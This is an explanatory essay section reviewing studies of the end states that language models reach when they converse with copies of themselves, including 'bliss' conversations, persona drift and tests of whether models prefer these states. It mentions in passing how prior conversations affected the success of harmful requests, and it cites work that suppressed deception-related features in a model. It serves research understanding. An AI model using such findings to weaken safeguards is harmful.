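Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tried to measure end states without relying on a list of phases. They had pairs of models debate 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it, usually for 20 turns. Some pairs were copies of the same model and others were different models. Ko and Geiping turned each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places similar texts close together, and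 subtracted the average embedding for its topic. A model's end region is the set of its final messages on all the topics when it debates itself.

In this study, an "attractor" is therefore a region of embedding space that a model's messages occupy after a fixed number of turns. This is a weaker definition than the one used in dynamical systems theory.

To check that the regions were separate, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model. They divided this by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its final messages from their centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping took a score above one as evidence of separation, but the score can't be less than one, because the distance to another model's messages already includes the model's own spread. Suppose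 the final messages of two models both fall at −1 and +1 on a line. The regions are identical, yet the score is 2, because the average squared distance between them is 2 and the spread is 1.

Four of the eight models scored below 2. For each one, Gemini Flash's final messages were closer on average to the centre of the model's region than the model's own messages were. The regions might still differ, since Gemini Flash's messages were tightly bunched, but the score doesn't show that they do.

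A better test compares how close each final message is to others from the same model and to those from different models. Ko and Geiping got 0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1, which indicates weak clustering, but random labels almost never scored as high. Two other checks suggest that the differences between models are real. When both sides had the neutral role of "discussant", the conversations still separated by model. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three different random seeds, each model ended in roughly the same region as before.

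For five of the eight models, however, variation across topics rose between the first turn and the last, by 31 to 159 per cent. It fell by 40 per cent for Gemini Flash, 37 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 13 per cent for Qwen 3.5. Ko and Geiping therefore describe the regions as broad. Rising variation is compatible with a large attractor, but it is not evidence that trajectories are converging on one.

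None of these checks disturbs a conversation that has already settled. An experimenter could disturb one by inserting a few messages from another model's debate at turn 20 and letting the original pair continue for 20 more turns. If the conversation returned to the region where it had settled after many such interruptions, it would be right to call that region an "attractor".

Different models also influenced each other unequally. Ko and Geiping took the end state each model reached when talking to a copy of itself, then measured how far it moved from that state towards its partner's when the two talked to each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, 27 per cent of the way on average, and its partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. Nemotron moved 59 per cent of the way. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 67 per cent, but it appears in only one of the 17 pairings,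 with GPT-4o mini.

Claude Haiku could resist without defending a goal, just as a boulder is harder to push than a marble but has no goal. To tell whether Claude Haiku is defending a goal, we would need to see whether it steers harder when its partner pulls harder.

### The format of the exchange

The format of these conversations may produce their endings. Two models that have to keep replying, with no task and no way to end the conversation, will eventually run out of things to say. If the format is the cause, changing it should change the endings even when both models stay the same.

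Anthropic tried this by letting either instance of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation at any time, and the instances did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other as before, but they typically stopped before any spiritual language, emojis or silence. Most of the bliss conversations therefore seem to happen only because the instances have to continue. Bliss was also less common in tests with a task, at 13 per cent within 50 turns, which fits this explanation, although those tests also used a different conversation partner.

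Repetition can also produce a recurrent pattern when the model has no conversation partner. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, in which a model paraphrases a text, then paraphrases the result, and so on. Eventually the model alternates between two wordings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to next-token prediction reinforcing itself. It would be odd to say that the model's goal is to alternate. Tacheny found in 2026 that the prompt strongly affects whether such a process converges or keeps producing new text.

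When GPT-4o mini debated itself in Ko and Geiping's study, the share of content that was social or transitional and made no argument also rose, from about 2 per cent in the first turns to 51 per cent in the last.

However, the format can't explain why different models end in different places. Anthropic used similar setups for several generations of Claude, and the typical ending changed from bliss to single emojis to circular discussion. Three of the seven models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied mostly stayed out of the bliss phases when given the same open-ended prompt.

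The format may matter more for what follows a conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues put finished conversations before harmful requests and found that models generally gave more safe responses afterwards, especially after bliss conversations. But these came mostly from different models than the other conversations. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less successful, so some of the benefit probably comes from any long conversation that settles into a steady style.

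### Small biases that grow

Scott Alexander suggested in 2025 that each instance reflects its partner's positive tendencies back in a slightly stronger form. A simple model shows how a small bias could then have a large effect. Let w be the warmth of a message, and suppose that

next w = 0.1 + 0.95w

Each reply keeps 95 per cent of the warmth of the message before it and adds 0.1. From a neutral start, warmth rises to 0.1, then 0.195, and eventually settles at 2, 20 times what the model adds in a single reply. As with the country's population, warmth can settle at this value without anyone storing it.

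If the partner returns half the warmth it receives and adds none, the first model's messages settle at about 0.19. If amplification explains the end state, a cool partner will prevent it, and we can calculate how much cooler the conversation will be from how each model answers single messages. A model aiming at a warmth of 2 would instead add more than 0.1 to compensate for its partner.

The mixed debates give this limited support. When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated itself, but almost any influence between partners would have that effect. To test amplification specifically, an experimenter could measure how warmly each model replies to messages of known warmth, and use the results to predict where new pairs will end up.

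Ko and Geiping also found that some tendencies grow and others don't. Across their debates, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the two sides had opposing roles. But when the roles were neutral, each model settled at its own level of support for the statements instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Anyone who explains the end states by amplification has to explain why it affects friendliness more than opinions.

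### The trained persona

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, gives a model a typical character. The end state might be that character with no human to restrain it, or it might be what remains when the model drifts away from that character. These possibilities lead to opposite predictions about the network's internal activity.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues identified a direction in the internal activity of language models that tracks how close a model is to its default assistant character. According to Ko and Geiping, models drift along this axis in long conversations, particularly when they reflect on themselves or talk to vulnerable users. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 are full of self-reflection, so we might expect drift there. When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activity far from the assistant end, the model often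 adopted a mystical, theatrical style. This supports drift as an explanation for bliss, but they studied models other than Claude Opus 4, and a style that an experimenter induces may have a different cause from one that develops over 30 turns. Researchers could test the explanation by holding a model near the assistant end throughout a conversation with its copy. If bliss disappears while the prompt and partner stay the same, drift along this axis was part of the cause.

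*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), another experiment on internal activity, makes it harder to dismiss the end state as role-play. It used prompts that kept single models attending to their own processing. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families then produced descriptions of subjective experience, so such talk doesn't require a second copy of the model. These descriptions resembled one another more closely than descriptions from control conditions did. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, suppressing features associated with deception and role-play made such reports more frequent. If the reports were merely role-play, we would expect them to become less frequent. But these were reports from one model, not the endings of long conversations, and a feature's label is only an approximate guide to what it does.

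Comparing the same network's conversations before and after post-training would test the persona explanation more directly. If only the post-trained version reached its usual ending, post-training would be the likely source, but if both versions reached it, the source would have to be the pretraining text or the format. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, but with a questionnaire about the world rather than conversations.

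### A preference for the end state

If Claude Opus 4 prefers bliss to other ways for a conversation to end, it should give up something else to reach bliss, work harder to reach it when a partner leads the conversation elsewhere, and choose to stay when it can leave. The other explanations don't predict these behaviors.

The exit option provides the most relevant evidence so far, and it counts against a preference for bliss, because the instances left before they reached it. Like Vaughan's pigeons, however, they may not have foreseen where their choices would lead. An experimenter could tell both instances how these conversations usually develop and then offer the exit again. If they then stayed until the conversation reached bliss, it would seem more likely that they had left early because they lacked foresight.

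The best evidence for a preference is that Claude Opus 4 sometimes reached bliss while it had a different task, which resembles persistence. But about 87 per cent of those conversations didn't reach bliss within 50 turns, and the auditor's replies may have contributed to it in the rest. If the auditor was a Claude model, as it was in another experiment in the same system card, it could have amplified tendencies it shared with Claude Opus 4. Repeating the tests with an auditor that always returned to the task would show whether Claude Opus 4 could reach bliss without the auditor's help.

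Anthropic also showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of its conversations and asked it to interpret them. Assuming it has some form of experience, the model described the conversations as positive and joyous, and concluded that they should continue. This is weak evidence that it had steered towards them. The model would probably describe many other friendly conversations as joyous, and it could approve of a state after reading about it without having acted to bring it about.

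The model's choices would be more informative, and Anthropic already had a way to measure them. It offered the model pairs of tasks, asked it to do whichever it preferred, and compared each task's rating with that of options such as doing nothing. About 87 per cent of harmful tasks rated below doing nothing, compared with 8 per cent of tasks with a positive impact. An experimenter could add "continue this conversation until it reaches silence" to these tasks. To measure the strength of any preference for it, she could pair it with tasks the model rates highly, or require tedious work before the conversation could continue. If the model still chose the conversation, it would be hard to explain the choice by the format or by amplification.

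The circular conversations of Claude Mythos Preview are a reason not to treat frequency as a sign of preference. More than half of the model's conversations with another instance of itself ended this way, but the two instances spent much of the time discussing how hard it was to end. In separate interviews that Anthropic reports in the model's system card, Mythos Preview said it would prefer to be able to end conversations, mainly because it considered consent important. If those answers are reliable, giving the instances a way to exit should make the circular ending much rarer.
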